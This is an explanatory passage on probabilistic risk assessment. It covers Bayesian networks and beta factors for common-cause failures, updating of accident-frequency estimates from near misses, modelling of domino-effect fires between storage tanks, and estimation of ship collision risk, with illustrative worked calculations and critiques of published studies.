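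Hauge and colleagues point out that instrumented barriers tend to share technology, surroundings and maintenance procedures, so links between their failures are probably common. Khakzad Rostami included some linked failures in his model of losing control of an offshore well. The model starts from a kick, an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water into the well during drilling. One pair links a cause of the kick to a failure of the equipment for detecting it, and another links a cause of the kick to a failure of the well's casing, one of the barriers against a blowout. The two failures in each pair are in separate trees of the bow-tie.

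### Do plants have the data?

Researchers who use both BNs and beta factors have tended to combine them rather than compare them, so there is little numerical evidence on which describes real plants better. Konovessis, He and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Dependent Failures in a Bayesian Belief Network*, placed a beta-factor model inside a BN for plugging and abandoning a well. They divided the shared causes into categories such as environment, maintenance and design, and used a checklist to adapt generic factors to the facility, since decommissioning projects have no established database of common-cause failures. Ban, Bao and Zhang likewise combined Bayesian, human-reliability and common-cause models for digital controls in nuclear plants. A numerical comparison would also need care, because a BN whose only input on shared causes is β must give the same result as the beta-factor model.

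The main objection to naming causes is that each one needs its own probabilities. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend modelling a shared cause explicitly when there are data for it, and covering the remaining causes with an implicit model such as the beta factor. Maintenance records often lack such data. Hauge and colleagues found that technicians commonly replaced a failed detector, or cleaned and lubricated a stuck valve, without looking for the root cause. Of the 11 common-cause events among pressure safety valves, seven had no recorded cause. Many multiple failures were recorded in the maintenance system without anyone identifying them as related.

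Even good failure records would not be enough to estimate the three probabilities in the two-sensor network, because counts of single and double failures yield only two. Suppose that miscalibration has probability 0.005, a quarter of its value in the example, and that each sensor fails with probability 0.60 when miscalibrated and 0.007 when correctly calibrated. Each sensor would then fail with overall probability 0.0100 and both with probability 0.0018, so the plant's failure records would look practically the same as before. Yet the probability of losing both sensors after a known miscalibration would be 0.36 instead of 0.09. To distinguish the two cases, the plant would have to record miscalibrations that did no harm, which are 49 per cent of all miscalibrations in the original example. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the same difficulty with the binomial failure rate model, which requires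 a count of the shocks that caused no channel to fail.

This objection is serious when a network's causes are guesses, but much less so when the plant already tracks them. Calibration checks, for example, are recorded. Shared equipment is even easier to track. At one installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire, and investigators traced the fault to the hydraulic unit that powered all of them, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues say that analysts should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. For causes that nobody has identified or counted, a beta factor from field data is more defensible.

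An analyst can use both a β factor and nodes for specific common causes in one model, provided that no cause is counted twice. For level transmitters, Hauge and colleagues attribute about 35 per cent of common-cause failures to operation, maintenance and modifications, a share based partly on judgement. If β is 0.15, these causes account for about 0.05 of it. An analyst who adds nodes for all of them should therefore lower β to about 0.10 to cover the remaining causes, and one who adds a node only for miscalibration should lower it by less.

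## How do near misses change the estimated probability of a major accident?

Most plants have never had a major accident, so their owners cannot estimate how often one will occur by counting past accidents. They do have precursors, which are near misses, barrier failures and minor incidents that could have developed into a major accident. If a tank's gauge reads too low and an operator stops the tank from overflowing, nothing spills, but an analyst can still use the gauge's failure to revise the estimated risk.

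The nuclear industry faced this problem first because serious reactor accidents are rare. In *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980) used Bayes' theorem to revise general failure rates from the literature with one plant's own records. In a thesis on process plants, Kalantarnia credits Meel and Seider (2006) with bringing this kind of updating to the chemical industry and adding a formula to predict the number of abnormal events in the next period.

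### From counts to a frequency

The usual method treats a barrier's PFD as uncertain and describes the uncertainty with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose mean is a / (a + b). An analyst can think of a as the failures and b as the successes in an imaginary earlier record. After f failures in n real demands, the distribution becomes

Beta(a + f, b + n − f), with mean (a + f) / (a + b + n)

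This beta-binomial rule is simple because the beta distribution and the probability of the data have the same form. The first is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the second to p^f × (1 − p)^(n−f). Multiplying them, as Bayes' theorem requires, just adds the exponents.

For initiating events, the analyst estimates a rate per year instead of a probability per demand. The analyst describes that rate with a gamma distribution, which works like an imaginary record of *a* events in *b* years. After *k* real events in *T* years, the gamma-Poisson rule gives a mean rate of (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*).

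An illustrative plant has three barriers between an initiating event and a major accident. Each barrier has a prior of Beta(1, 99), as though it had failed once in 100 demands. The prior for the rate of initiating events is equivalent to two events in one year. Over the next 25 years the plant has 50 initiating events, so the estimated rate is 52 / 26, which is still two a year. The first barrier fails three times. The second has to act those three times and fails once, so the third has to act once, and it works.

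| Barrier | Failures and demands | Prior mean PFD | Posterior mean PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 in 50 | 0.01 | 4/150 = 0.0267 |
| Second | 1 in 3 | 0.01 | 2/103 = 0.0194 |
| Third | 0 in 1 | 0.01 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |

If the barriers are independent, the estimated accident frequency before the data was 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002 a year. With the data, it is 2 × 0.0267 × 0.0194 × 0.0099, or about 0.00001 a year. The estimate has risen fivefold although the plant has had no accident.

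The size of the increase depends heavily on the prior. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 0.01, but it carries the weight of only 10 earlier demands and gives a final estimate of 0.00008 a year. Beta(10, 990) carries the weight of 1,000 demands and gives 0.0000027 a year. The analyst chooses this weight before seeing the data, and here the choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 30, so a report that gives only one of these figures omits most of the uncertainty.

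Meel and Seider's prediction formula follows from the gamma-Poisson rule. If A is the total number of events, real and imaginary, and B is the total number of years, the probability of k events next year is

P(k) = [Γ(A + k) / (Γ(A) × k!)] × (B / (B + 1))^A × (1 / (B + 1))^k

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The distribution is a negative binomial, which is wider than the Poisson distribution because it allows for uncertainty about the rate. After 25 years of data the difference is small. The probability of a year without initiating events is 0.141, compared with 0.135 if the rate were known to be exactly two per year.

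### This accident or the next one?

The diagnoses in the earlier examples revised the probability of a cause in a single event. After the petrol tank overflowed, the probability that the inlet valve had stuck rose from 0.003 to 0.60. The 0.60 applies only to the filling that ended in the overflow, and doesn't mean the valve will stick in 60 per cent of future fillings.

To forecast how the valve will behave, the analyst has to revise the underlying probability that it sticks. Suppose the 0.003 is the mean of Beta(3, 997). The new estimate would be 4/1001 if the investigators found that the valve had stuck, and 3/1001 if they found that it had worked. Since they are only 60 per cent sure that it stuck, the analyst weights the two results by 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 3.6/1001, or 0.0036. The overflow therefore raises the probability that the valve stuck that day from 0.003 to 0.6, but raises the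 probability that it will stick at the next filling only from 0.003 to 0.0036.

Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, call the first kind of revision "probability updating" and the second "probability adapting". They studied a 2006 fire that killed one person at a factory in Illinois. A faulty temperature control let a tank of flammable solvents boil, a broken fan belt stopped the ventilation, and the escaping vapour ignited. They drew a bow-tie with eight possible outcomes, took failure probabilities from an offshore reliability handbook, and converted the bow-tie to a BN.

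For probability updating, the evidence entered in the network was a fire that had caused moderate damage and few deaths. The most probable explanation was that the pneumatic control unit, the infrared thermometer and the fan belt had all failed. For probability adapting, the data entered were the number of times each outcome had occurred in each of four years. The first two years, for example, had four escapes of vapour that did not ignite and one fire. By the end of the fourth year, the estimated probability of the worst outcome, a fire with severe damage and many deaths, had risen by four orders of magnitude, even though the data included no such fire.

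Khakzad Rostami states in his thesis that the yearly counts were hypothetical, so the result demonstrates the calculation but is not evidence about the Illinois factory. The numbers also don't support his conclusion that, without better safety measures, the worst fire could be expected in the near future. The prior probability was 0.0000000175, and multiplying it by 10,000 gives only about 0.0002.

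### What data have researchers used?

Kalantarnia tested the method on American pressurised-water reactors that had lost their outside power supply. The priors and counts came from an analysis of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme that tracks accident precursors. There were two such losses in 1993, and the prediction formula gave 2.08 for 1994. The prediction was based on the two losses, so the numbers were almost certain to be close, but Kalantarnia treated the match as confirmation of the method. A valid test would have compared the 2.08 with the number of losses in 1994.

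Kalantarnia then applied the method to an offshore separator, a vessel that separates oil from gas, and to the refinery explosion at Texas City in 2005. The initiating event for the separator was excess flow through its inlet, which did not occur in the first three years and occurred once in each of the next two.

| End of year | Excess-flow events so far | Expected events next year |
|---|---|---|
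| 1 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.407 |

A single event in the fourth year raised the estimate more than fourfold, because the prior counted as less than half a year of experience. The separator's five-year record came from "safety expert feedback" and is inconsistent. It lists dozens of outcomes of excess flow in the first year but no excess-flow events that year. This case, too, is therefore best read as a demonstration.

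Chati, Zerrouki and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Furnace System Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, studied a furnace at a gas treatment unit in Hassi R'mel, Algeria. They combined a bow-tie with a dynamic BN, which repeats its variables at successive points in time so that failure probabilities can change as precursors accumulate. They concluded that the case study validated the model's ability to update risk estimates in real time. This shows that the method can run on a model of an operating unit, but someone would have to compare the updated estimates with later failures to find out whether they are more accurate.

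### Learning from other sites

One plant rarely has enough failures to support its own estimate, but an average over many plants can hide a bad one. Hierarchical Bayesian models are a compromise in which each plant has its own probability of failure on demand (PFD), drawn from a distribution for the whole group. The analyst estimates the group distribution, including how much the plants differ, from all the plants' records, and then updates it with each plant's own counts to estimate that plant's PFD.

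Suppose the records of many plants give a group distribution of Beta(1, 49) for one type of valve. This distribution has a mean of 0.02 and carries the same weight as data from 50 demands. The numbers are illustrative, and the group distribution is treated as known for simplicity.

| Plant | Failures and demands | PFD from the plant's record alone | PFD with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 10 | 0 | 0.017 |
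| B | 3 in 50 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| C | 12 in 400 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Pooling keeps the estimated failure probability for plant A's valve from being zero after only ten demands. It hardly affects plant C, which has a long record. Plant B is harder to judge because the right estimate depends on why its valves failed. If the three failures were bad luck, 0.040 is the better estimate, but if the valves there corrode in salty air and those at the other plants do not, pooling understates a real problem. The method assumes that, before looking at the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect one plant to be worse than another. An analyst who has such a reason should put the plants in separate groups or include the difference in the model.

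Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, applied this approach to 137 fires on offshore installations in United States waters between 2004 and 2016. The data came from investigation reports by the federal offshore safety regulator. Halim extracted contributing factors from each report, such as design flaws and departures from procedure, and found that their rates had changed over time. The gamma-Poisson rule assumes a constant rate, so Halim used a power law instead:

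expected number of events up to time t = (t / s)^c

Here s sets the time scale, and events become more frequent over time if c is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. Design flaws and inadequate job safety analyses (reviews of a task's hazards before work starts) became rarer, while most of the other factors became more frequent. Halim then added near-miss data from one facility to estimate when its next critical failure might occur, and used a Bayesian network to combine the factors into probabilities of barrier failure.

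This study has a firmer basis than the hypothetical examples because it starts from real accidents. Its trends still depend on which factors investigators wrote in their reports. If investigators looked harder for departures from procedure, the number recorded would rise even if crews behaved as before.

### When the counts mislead

Staff do not report every near miss. *Analysis of Management Actions, Human Behavior, and Process Reliability in Chemical Plants* treats the use of a near-miss system as a game between managers, engineers and operators, in which operators weigh incentives against extra work. National records can also contain few near misses. According to Bellamy (2018), a Dutch database contained 330 major-hazard accidents in which a dangerous substance escaped, but only 59 near misses, all from one company.

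In the illustrative plant with three barriers, suppose the first barrier failed six times, but staff did not report three of those failures because the second barrier worked. The correct counts are then 6 in 50 for the first barrier and 1 in 6 for the second, which give an accident frequency of 0.000017 a year instead of 0.00001. If staff later begin to report every failure, the estimate will rise although the plant is no more dangerous. A manager whose bonus depends on a low estimate would have a reason to discourage reports.

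Automatic records avoid some of the problems with incident reports. Companies have become more interested in alarm databases as a source of near-miss data (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2013), and researchers have used them to estimate failure probabilities for individual safety systems. Alarm databases can also help establish how many times a system was called on to act (the number of demands), which incident reports usually omit.

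The number of failures means little without the number of demands. Suppose a mixing tank's overflow probability per batch has a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 0.01, and the tank then overflows five times. An analyst who enters only the five overflows gets 6/105, or 0.057. If the plant made 500 batches in that time, the correct figure is 6/600, or 0.01, the same as the prior mean. Analysts can also easily miscount recorded demands. One of Kalantarnia's worked examples had two demands and one failure, but the calculation added one failure and two successes instead of one, giving a probability of 0.826 rather than the correct 0.889.

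Companies also change their plants after an incident, which makes old data less relevant, and an analyst who keeps counting failures from problems that have been fixed will overestimate the risk. Vatn (2006) suggests that analysts can lower a failure rate to some extent when a new design has removed one of the causes. If two of the first barrier's three failures in the three-barrier plant came from a part that engineers have since replaced, removing them from the count halves the estimated accident frequency. But this assumes that the repair worked and that the new part has no faults of its own, so an analyst who deletes failures after every repair will end up underestimating the risk.

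The last barrier is the hardest to assess because it rarely has to act. The third barrier in the example had one demand in 25 years, so its estimated PFD still comes almost entirely from the prior. If its true PFD were 0.05, the accident frequency would be five times as high, yet the barrier would have had a 95 per cent chance of working on that occasion. Routine tests provide more demands, though a planned test may not reproduce the conditions of an emergency.

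In *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation*, Moskowitz (2016) tried to improve the prior. He studied a plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas, using data from the industrial gas company Air Liquide. The plant's first line of defence acted often enough for him to fit models of the process and of how quickly operators responded to alarms. He ran these models many times to estimate how often a less frequently used safety system would fail, and used the results as a prior to be updated with alarm data. This prior is calculated from observed behaviour instead of guessed, but the simulation can include only the disturbances its author thought of.

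If two barriers share a cause of failure, as the miscalibrated level sensors did, the record of one is evidence about the other. The illustrative estimate of 0.00001 is based on independent barriers, which rules this out. Suppose instead that maintenance at the plant is either good, giving each barrier a PFD of 0.005, or poor, giving each a PFD of 0.055. If the prior probability of poor maintenance is 0.10, the average PFD is still 0.01. After four failures and 50 successes across the three barriers, the probability of poor maintenance rises to 0.99. Although the third barrier has never failed, its estimated PFD rises to 0.055. The estimated accident frequency is then 0.00033 a year, over 30 times the figure for independent barriers.

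Real barriers are seldom linked this closely. Some researchers use copulas, which are functions that join the separate uncertainties about each barrier into one distribution without specifying a common cause. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a precursor model of this kind and a plan to test it with chemical companies, including Rohm & Haas. Such a model still needs an estimate of how strongly the barriers are linked. The best direct evidence is how often the second barrier fails after the first has failed. In the example, that evidence consists of three demands in 25 years.

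## How do Bayesian networks model an accident that spreads between plant units?

In 1995, lightning ignited a tank of petroleum product at Cilacap in Indonesia, and the fire spread to six other tanks. Safety researchers call such a chain of accidents a domino effect. Most of the models described so far end with the first overflow, leak or fire, while a domino model starts from that event and estimates which units the accident will reach next.

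An accident can spread in three ways. A fire heats nearby vessels, an explosion sends out a blast wave, and a bursting vessel throws fragments. Analysts call the first accident the primary event, and those that follow secondary, tertiary and so on.

### How much heat or blast does it take?

The analyst first calculates the load each neighbouring unit would receive and compares it with a damage threshold. Cozzani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Approach*, describe thresholds as cautious values below which escalation is not credible. For heat, analysts commonly use 15 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²) for tanks at atmospheric pressure, and 45 or 50 kW/m² for pressurised vessels. Blast thresholds vary more. Khakzad Rostami used 7 kilopascals for atmospheric tanks, while Khakzad, Amyotte and colleagues (2018), in *How to address model uncertainty in the escalation of domino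 effects?*, give 22 kilopascals. Fragments can fly so far that a threshold rules out few targets, so analysts estimate the probability that a fragment hits and damages a unit.

For units above the threshold, a probit relation turns the load into a probability of damage:

Y = a + b × ln(V)

P(damage) = Φ(Y − 5)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and analysts fit a and b to damage data. V is the pressure on the vessel in a blast, or the time the vessel would take to fail in a fire.

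*Quantitative risk assessment of domino effect in Natech scenarios triggered by lightning* (Misuri, Antonioni and Cozzani, 2020) gives an example in which a burning petrol tank exposes its neighbour to 17.3 kW/m², and the neighbour would fail after 668 seconds (11.13 minutes). The published probabilities fit a = 9.25 and b = −1.85 with time in minutes, so Y is 4.79 and the probability of damage is 0.417. At 40.2 kW/m², the tank would fail after 258 seconds, and the probability is 0.94. Time matters because firefighters may control the first fire before the second tank fails.

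### Three tanks

Suppose tank 1 is on fire. Tank 2 catches fire with probability 0.3. Tank 3 catches fire with probability 0.1 if tank 2 survives, and 0.4 if tank 2 burns and adds its heat. These numbers are illustrative. The network has arrows from tank 1 to the other two tanks and from tank 2 to tank 3, and the probability that tank 3 burns is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19

The probability of losing both tanks is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Treating the losses as independent would give only 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057. If tank 3 has burned, the probability that tank 2 burned too is 0.12 / 0.19, or 0.63.

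### Eight tanks and four levels

Khakzad, Khan and colleagues (2013), in *Domino Effect Analysis Using Bayesian Networks*, turned this idea into a general method, which Khakzad Rostami also sets out in his thesis. The analyst gives each unit a node and chooses a primary unit that is reasonably likely to have an accident and holds enough hazardous material to damage others. From the neighbours whose thresholds the accident exceeds, the analyst selects those with the highest damage probability as secondary units and draws arrows to them from the primary unit. The analyst then repeats these steps outwards from the secondary units.

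Loads can act together. In a small example from the thesis, one tank receives 8.3 kW/m² from the primary fire and 9.3 from a secondary fire. Neither reaches the threshold of 15, but their sum of 17.6 does, so the tank gets an arrow from each. Blast waves last only seconds and seldom coincide. To combine separate causes, the method uses a "noisy-OR" rule, which multiplies the probabilities of surviving each one:

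P(damage) = 1 − (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × ...

Extra nodes calculate which level of spread the accident reaches. The first level requires the primary accident and at least one secondary accident, the second also requires at least one tertiary accident, and so on.

The main case study was a farm of eight tanks, D1 to D8, each holding 2,000 tonnes of petrol. The primary unit, D1, had a pool fire with probability 0.00001 and a vapour cloud explosion with probability 0.000002. Any damaged tank then burned or exploded with equal probability. D2 and D4 were the secondary units, D3, D5 and D7 the tertiary units, and D6 and D8 the quaternary units. D5's probability of damage was 0.0211 given an explosion at D1, 0.0000054 given a fire at D2, and 0.0685 given an explosion at D4. If all three occurred, the noisy-OR rule gave a probability of 0.088. The accident reached the third level with probability 0.0000000019,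 or in about one in 6,000 primary accidents.

The researchers then entered a fire at D6 as evidence. D6 was a quaternary unit, so the network should have put the accident at the third level with certainty, but it gave this a probability of only 0.29. In the most probable sequence, D1 exploded and set off D5 directly, without involving D2 or D4. The researchers therefore moved D5 to the secondary units and redrew the arrows. In the new network, about one in 40 primary accidents spread, and the levels were consistent with the evidence.

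Redrawing the network also changed the most probable path to D6, which now ran through an explosion at D2, although the probabilities barely changed. Given the fire at D6, the probability of an explosion was 0.559 at D5 and 0.551 at D2 in the first network, and 0.549 at D5 and 0.560 at D2 in the second. A manager who saw only the "most probable path" would have protected a different tank in each case because of a difference of about 0.01.

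The damage probabilities matter much more. Explosions caused nearly all the spread in this case because the model gave one fire a very low probability of starting another. In the thesis's small example, heat radiation of 19.3 kW/m² damages a tank with probability 0.000003. Misuri and colleagues give 0.417 for a slightly weaker fire, which is more than 100,000 times as high. The tanks and the formulas for time to failure differ, but if 0.417 applied to D2 and D4 when D1 burned, the first-level probability would be over 20 times as high, and fires would be the main danger.

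### Which tank burns first?

The three-tank network represents tank 2 heating tank 3, but not the reverse. Suppose a fire at tank 3 would raise the probability of losing tank 2 from 0.3 to 0.6. A BN allows no loops, so the analyst cannot add an arrow from tank 3 back to tank 2 and has to choose one direction.

*A Tutorial on Fire Domino Effect Modeling Using Bayesian Networks* (2021) shows that event trees have the same weakness. For one set of three tanks, the probability that the fire would reach both neighbours was 0.20 when the tree branched on tank 2 first and 0.18 when it branched on tank 3 first.

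A dynamic BN avoids the loop by representing each tank separately at each time step. An arrow can run from tank 2 at one step to tank 3 at the next, and another from tank 3 to tank 2, because both point forward in time. In the illustrative case, tank 1's fire ignites only tank 2 in the first step with probability 0.27, only tank 3 with probability 0.07, and both with probability 0.03. If only one ignites, its fire can help ignite the other in the second step. Tank 3 survives the first step with probability 0.9 and should survive the combined fires in tanks 1 and 2 with probability 0.6, so if it survives the first step, it fails in the second with probability 1 − 0.6/0.9 = 0.33. The corresponding probability for tank 2 is 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43. The probability of losing both tanks is therefore 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.33 + 0.07 × 0.43 = 0.15.

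| Illustrative model | Tank 2 burns | Tank 3 burns | Both burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, arrow from tank 2 to tank 3 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Static, arrow from tank 3 to tank 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Dynamic, arrows both ways | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Each static network leaves out one way of losing both tanks. Neither models time, so tank 3's probability of 0.19 is the same whether the tank would burn after ten minutes or five hours.

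In their 2018 paper, Khakzad and colleagues compared static and dynamic networks for four petrol tanks. To keep the demonstration simple, they replaced the probit with P = 1 − 15/Q, where Q is the heat received in kW/m². The burning tank sent 38 kW/m² to one neighbour and 22 kW/m² to another. The static network gave these neighbours fire probabilities of 0.61 and 0.32, and the dynamic network gave 0.85 and 0.54. They concluded that the static network underestimated the danger because it left out possible sequences of fire spread.

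Most of that increase arises because the dynamic network gives the first fire another chance to ignite any neighbour that survived the first step. A second chance alone raises the two probabilities to 1 − (15/38)² = 0.84 and 1 − (15/22)² = 0.54. With only one chance for the first fire, escalation from the other tanks would raise them to 0.63 and 0.40. A fire that burns longer has more opportunity to spread, but to model this, each probability must refer to a stated length of time, and this rule contains no time. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of steps. In a six-tank example with two primary fires, the probability of losing one of the tanks was 0.61 after two steps and 0.98 after four. Khakzad and colleagues warn that all the probabilities approach 1 with enough steps, and they set the number of steps from the shortest routes between tanks.

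They also rank the tanks by their probability of catching fire and treat this ranking as the most likely order of the fires. That is risky, because a tank between two others may be the most likely to burn eventually and still burn last.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids loops by generating thousands of possible accidents. In each run, the computer randomly selects which tanks fail, updates the heat on the remaining tanks and continues until the spread stops. In the three-tank case, about 1,500 of 10,000 runs would end with both neighbours burning. Khakzad Rostami reports that Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues used this technique for domino effects in 2010. The drawback is that an analyst who wants the causes of a rare outcome must discard every run that ended differently.

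A Petri net represents the same process with tokens that move between states. A token might move from "tank 2 heating" to "tank 2 burning" after a random delay, provided that tank 1 is still alight. Petri nets suit questions of timing because they can contain loops and their delays can follow any distribution. *Risk Assessment of Industrial Domino Effects Using Stochastic Petri Nets* combines a Petri net with Monte Carlo simulation to model a petrol tank farm. The 2021 tutorial still favours BNs because they update probabilities from evidence more readily. This advantage matters more to investigators working backwards from damage than to a designer who wants to know how soon a fire will reach the next tank.

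### Firefighters and lightning

Dynamic networks can include attempts to stop the spread. *Application of dynamic Bayesian network to performance assessment of fire protection systems* (Khakzad, Landucci and Reniers, 2017) models protection systems that deteriorate during the accident. *Which Fire to Extinguish First?* (Khakzad, 2018) applies a similar network to firefighting in oil terminals.

The 2021 tutorial uses a small example with five tanks in a row. Tanks 2 and 3 are burning, each sends 40 kW/m² of heat to its neighbours, and the crew can work on only two tanks. Foam cuts the heat from a burning tank to 40 per cent of its original level, and cooling water cuts the heat that an exposed tank absorbs to 70 per cent. The tutorial adds a decision node for the crew's choice and a node for the resulting loss, which makes the BN an influence diagram.

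Under the rule P = 1 − 15/Q, putting foam on both burning tanks lowers the probability of losing each of tanks 1 and 4 from 0.63 to 0.06. The expected number of further tanks lost is then 0.16, the lowest of the six options. Putting foam on tank 3 and water on tank 4 would protect tank 4 completely but leave tank 1 at 0.63. The ranking depends on how effective the foam is assumed to be. If foam only halved the heat, the expected loss would be 0.66 tanks with foam on both fires and 0.63 with foam on tank 3 and water on tank 4, which would make the second plan the better choice.

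Natural hazards can also start these accidents. Misuri and colleagues estimated the risk from lightning at a fictitious site with six petrol tanks and four pressurised vessels. For each tank that lightning could set alight, they calculated the probability of damage to every neighbour and then the frequency of every combination of damaged neighbours. For a fire at one tank, the most frequent outcome was the loss of all five units within reach, with a frequency of about 0.00003 a year. In parts of the site, the risk to an individual was up to 100 times as high as in an analysis of conventional accidents alone.

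This calculation did not use a BN, and it treated the neighbours' failures as independent once the first tank was burning. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for lightning, which usually strikes one tank. A flood or earthquake can damage several tanks and their fire protection at once, and Misuri and colleagues cite a survey in which experts expected safety systems to fail more often in such events. A BN could represent this with a hazard node that has arrows to both the tanks and the barriers, the same approach used for the miscalibrated sensors.

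### Comparisons with real accidents

Researchers have mostly compared domino models with one another. Khakzad and colleagues checked their 2018 dynamic network against earlier models. *Risk based domino effect analysis for fire and explosion accident* reports that a dynamic Bayesian network agreed with a fuzzy inference system, which uses graded categories such as "high" and "low". Such agreement is weak evidence that the models are accurate, because models that use the same thresholds and damage probabilities share any errors in those values.

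*Domino Effect Model Applied to the Hertfordshire Oil Storage Terminal* (2013), a conference poster, studied a real accident. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the terminal, also known as Buncefield, for about forty minutes before anyone noticed. Reconstructing one accident can show whether a model includes the path the accident took, but it provides little evidence of whether the model gave that path the right probability.

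Testing these probabilities would require data on many fires, including some that did not spread. Misuri and colleagues list 12 fires started by lightning between 1967 and 2002, but they chose them as examples of domino effects, so all 12 spread. To find out whether 0.417 or 0.000003 is closer to the true probability for a tank exposed to moderate heat, researchers would also have to count the tanks that stood beside a fire and survived, and record how much heat they received and what the firefighters did.

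## How do Bayesian networks estimate the risk of ship collision and grounding?

Ships in a busy strait pass one another thousands of times a year and almost never collide. The few collisions on record are too small a sample to show how the risk changes with traffic or weather, so analysts calculate it in two parts. They first count the cases in which ships would collide or run aground if nobody on board reacted, and call these cases candidates. They then multiply by the causation probability, which is the probability that a ship on a collision or grounding course fails to avoid the accident:

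accidents per year = candidates per year × causation probability

*Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies* (Friis-Hansen, 2007) dates the method to 1974. Fujii and colleagues developed it for Japanese straits and MacDuff for the Dover Strait. MacDuff assumed that ships were scattered at random across the channel and took no evasive action. This predicted too many accidents, so MacDuff multiplied the result by a correction factor and named that factor the causation probability. The factor corrected the total but did not explain why some ships fail to turn. Researchers later built BNs to explain these failures.

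### From ship tracks to candidates

Most of the information for counting candidates now comes from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. AIS records show how many ships of each type use a route and how far they spread to either side of it. Without these records, analysts had to assume the spread. One proposal used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one ship length, and another used 40 per cent of the channel's width.

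Suppose two routes cross at right angles, and each carries 16,200 ships a year. In this illustrative case, every ship is 150 metres long and 30 metres wide and sails at 7.5 metres per second (about 15 knots). A ship needs 24 seconds to clear the crossing point, so two ships on steady courses will touch if they arrive within 24 seconds of each other. For each ship on the first route, the expected number of ships from the second route in that 48-second window is 16,200 × 48 / 31,536,000, or 0.0247. Over a year this gives 16,200 × 0.0247 = 400 candidates. With a causation probability of 0.00013, the estimate is

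400 × 0.00013 = 0.052 collisions a year, or about one in 19 years

The number of collision candidates is proportional to the product of the two traffic flows, so 20 per cent more ships on each route would mean 44 per cent more candidates.

Ships meeting head-on are a different problem, because they may pass well to one side of each other. Friis-Hansen's formula for a straight stretch of route is

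candidates per year = L × (V1 + V2) / (V1 × V2) × Q1 × Q2 × P(overlap)

L is the length of the stretch, V1 and V2 are the speeds in the two directions, and Q1 and Q2 are the numbers of ships per year. Everything before P(overlap) gives the number of meetings. If both streams have a normal spread, the probability that two ships' paths overlap is

P(overlap) = Φ((B − μ) / σ) − Φ((−B − μ) / σ)

Here B is the average breadth of the two ships, μ is the distance between the centres of the two streams, and σ is the combined spread of the streams, √(σ1² + σ2²).

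For an illustrative 10-kilometre stretch with 5,000 ships a year in each direction, at the same speed and breadth as before, the formula gives about 2,100 meetings a year. If both streams follow the same centre line, each with a standard deviation of 200 metres, P(overlap) is 0.084 and there are about 180 collision candidates a year. Moving the centre lines one kilometre apart cuts the number of candidates to 0.35 a year. At that distance, however, the result depends on the few ships that stray far from their lane, and a normal distribution may describe them badly.

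### Opening up the causation probability

Analysts first tried to explain the causation probability with fault trees. Friis-Hansen discusses one for a ship heading towards a fixed object, in which the ship fails to turn if the officer fails, or if the radar fails in poor visibility. A sleeping officer accounted for 60 per cent of the total. Friis-Hansen doubted this figure for confined waters, where crews should be especially alert, and objected that the tree left out the tasks an officer must perform to avoid an accident.

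The BN that Friis-Hansen preferred follows those tasks. Weather and daylight affect visibility, which determines how far away the officer can see the other ship. That distance and the ships' relative speed determine how much time the officer has to act. The officer can also detect the ship by radar, and other duties, stress and training affect how often he or she looks.

A smaller illustrative network shows the calculation along one path, from visibility and watchkeeping through detection and decision to the manoeuvre. In this network, visibility is poor 3 per cent of the time and the officer is distracted 5 per cent of the time. The probability of not detecting the other ship in time depends on both.

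| Visibility | Officer attentive | Officer distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In poor visibility, the officer misses the other ship with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295. An officer who detects it makes the wrong decision with probability 0.003, and after a correct decision the manoeuvre fails with probability 0.001. This ship therefore fails to avoid the other with probability 1 − 0.9705 × 0.997 × 0.999, or 0.033, compared with 0.0099 in good visibility.

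Suppose that either ship can prevent the collision by acting alone, so that both must fail. The two officers work independently but in the same visibility, which gives a causation probability of

0.97 × 0.0099² + 0.03 × 0.033² = 0.00013

This is the value in the crossing example, but an analyst can now change its parts. If better watchkeeping halved the time officers are distracted, the causation probability would fall to 0.00007, and ships would collide at the crossing about every 35 years instead of every 19. After a collision, the probability that visibility was poor rises from 0.03 to 0.26.

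Friis-Hansen's full two-ship network also links the ships through shared conditions. It gave a causation probability of 0.00009 for ships with conventional bridges, close to the 0.0000841 that Friis-Hansen derived from Fujii and Mizuki's accident data. The second figure is a weighted average of the values for head-on, overtaking and crossing collisions. Fujii and Mizuki's ranges for these values extend by a factor of about two in either direction, so the data cannot confirm such a close match, but they suggest that the network's estimate has the right order of magnitude.

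### How does IWRAP use these factors?

IWRAP is a program that estimates accident frequencies in a waterway. It is associated with IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, such as buoys and lighthouses. The user divides the routes into straight legs and enters the traffic on each. The program then counts the candidates for each type of accident and multiplies each count by a causation factor.

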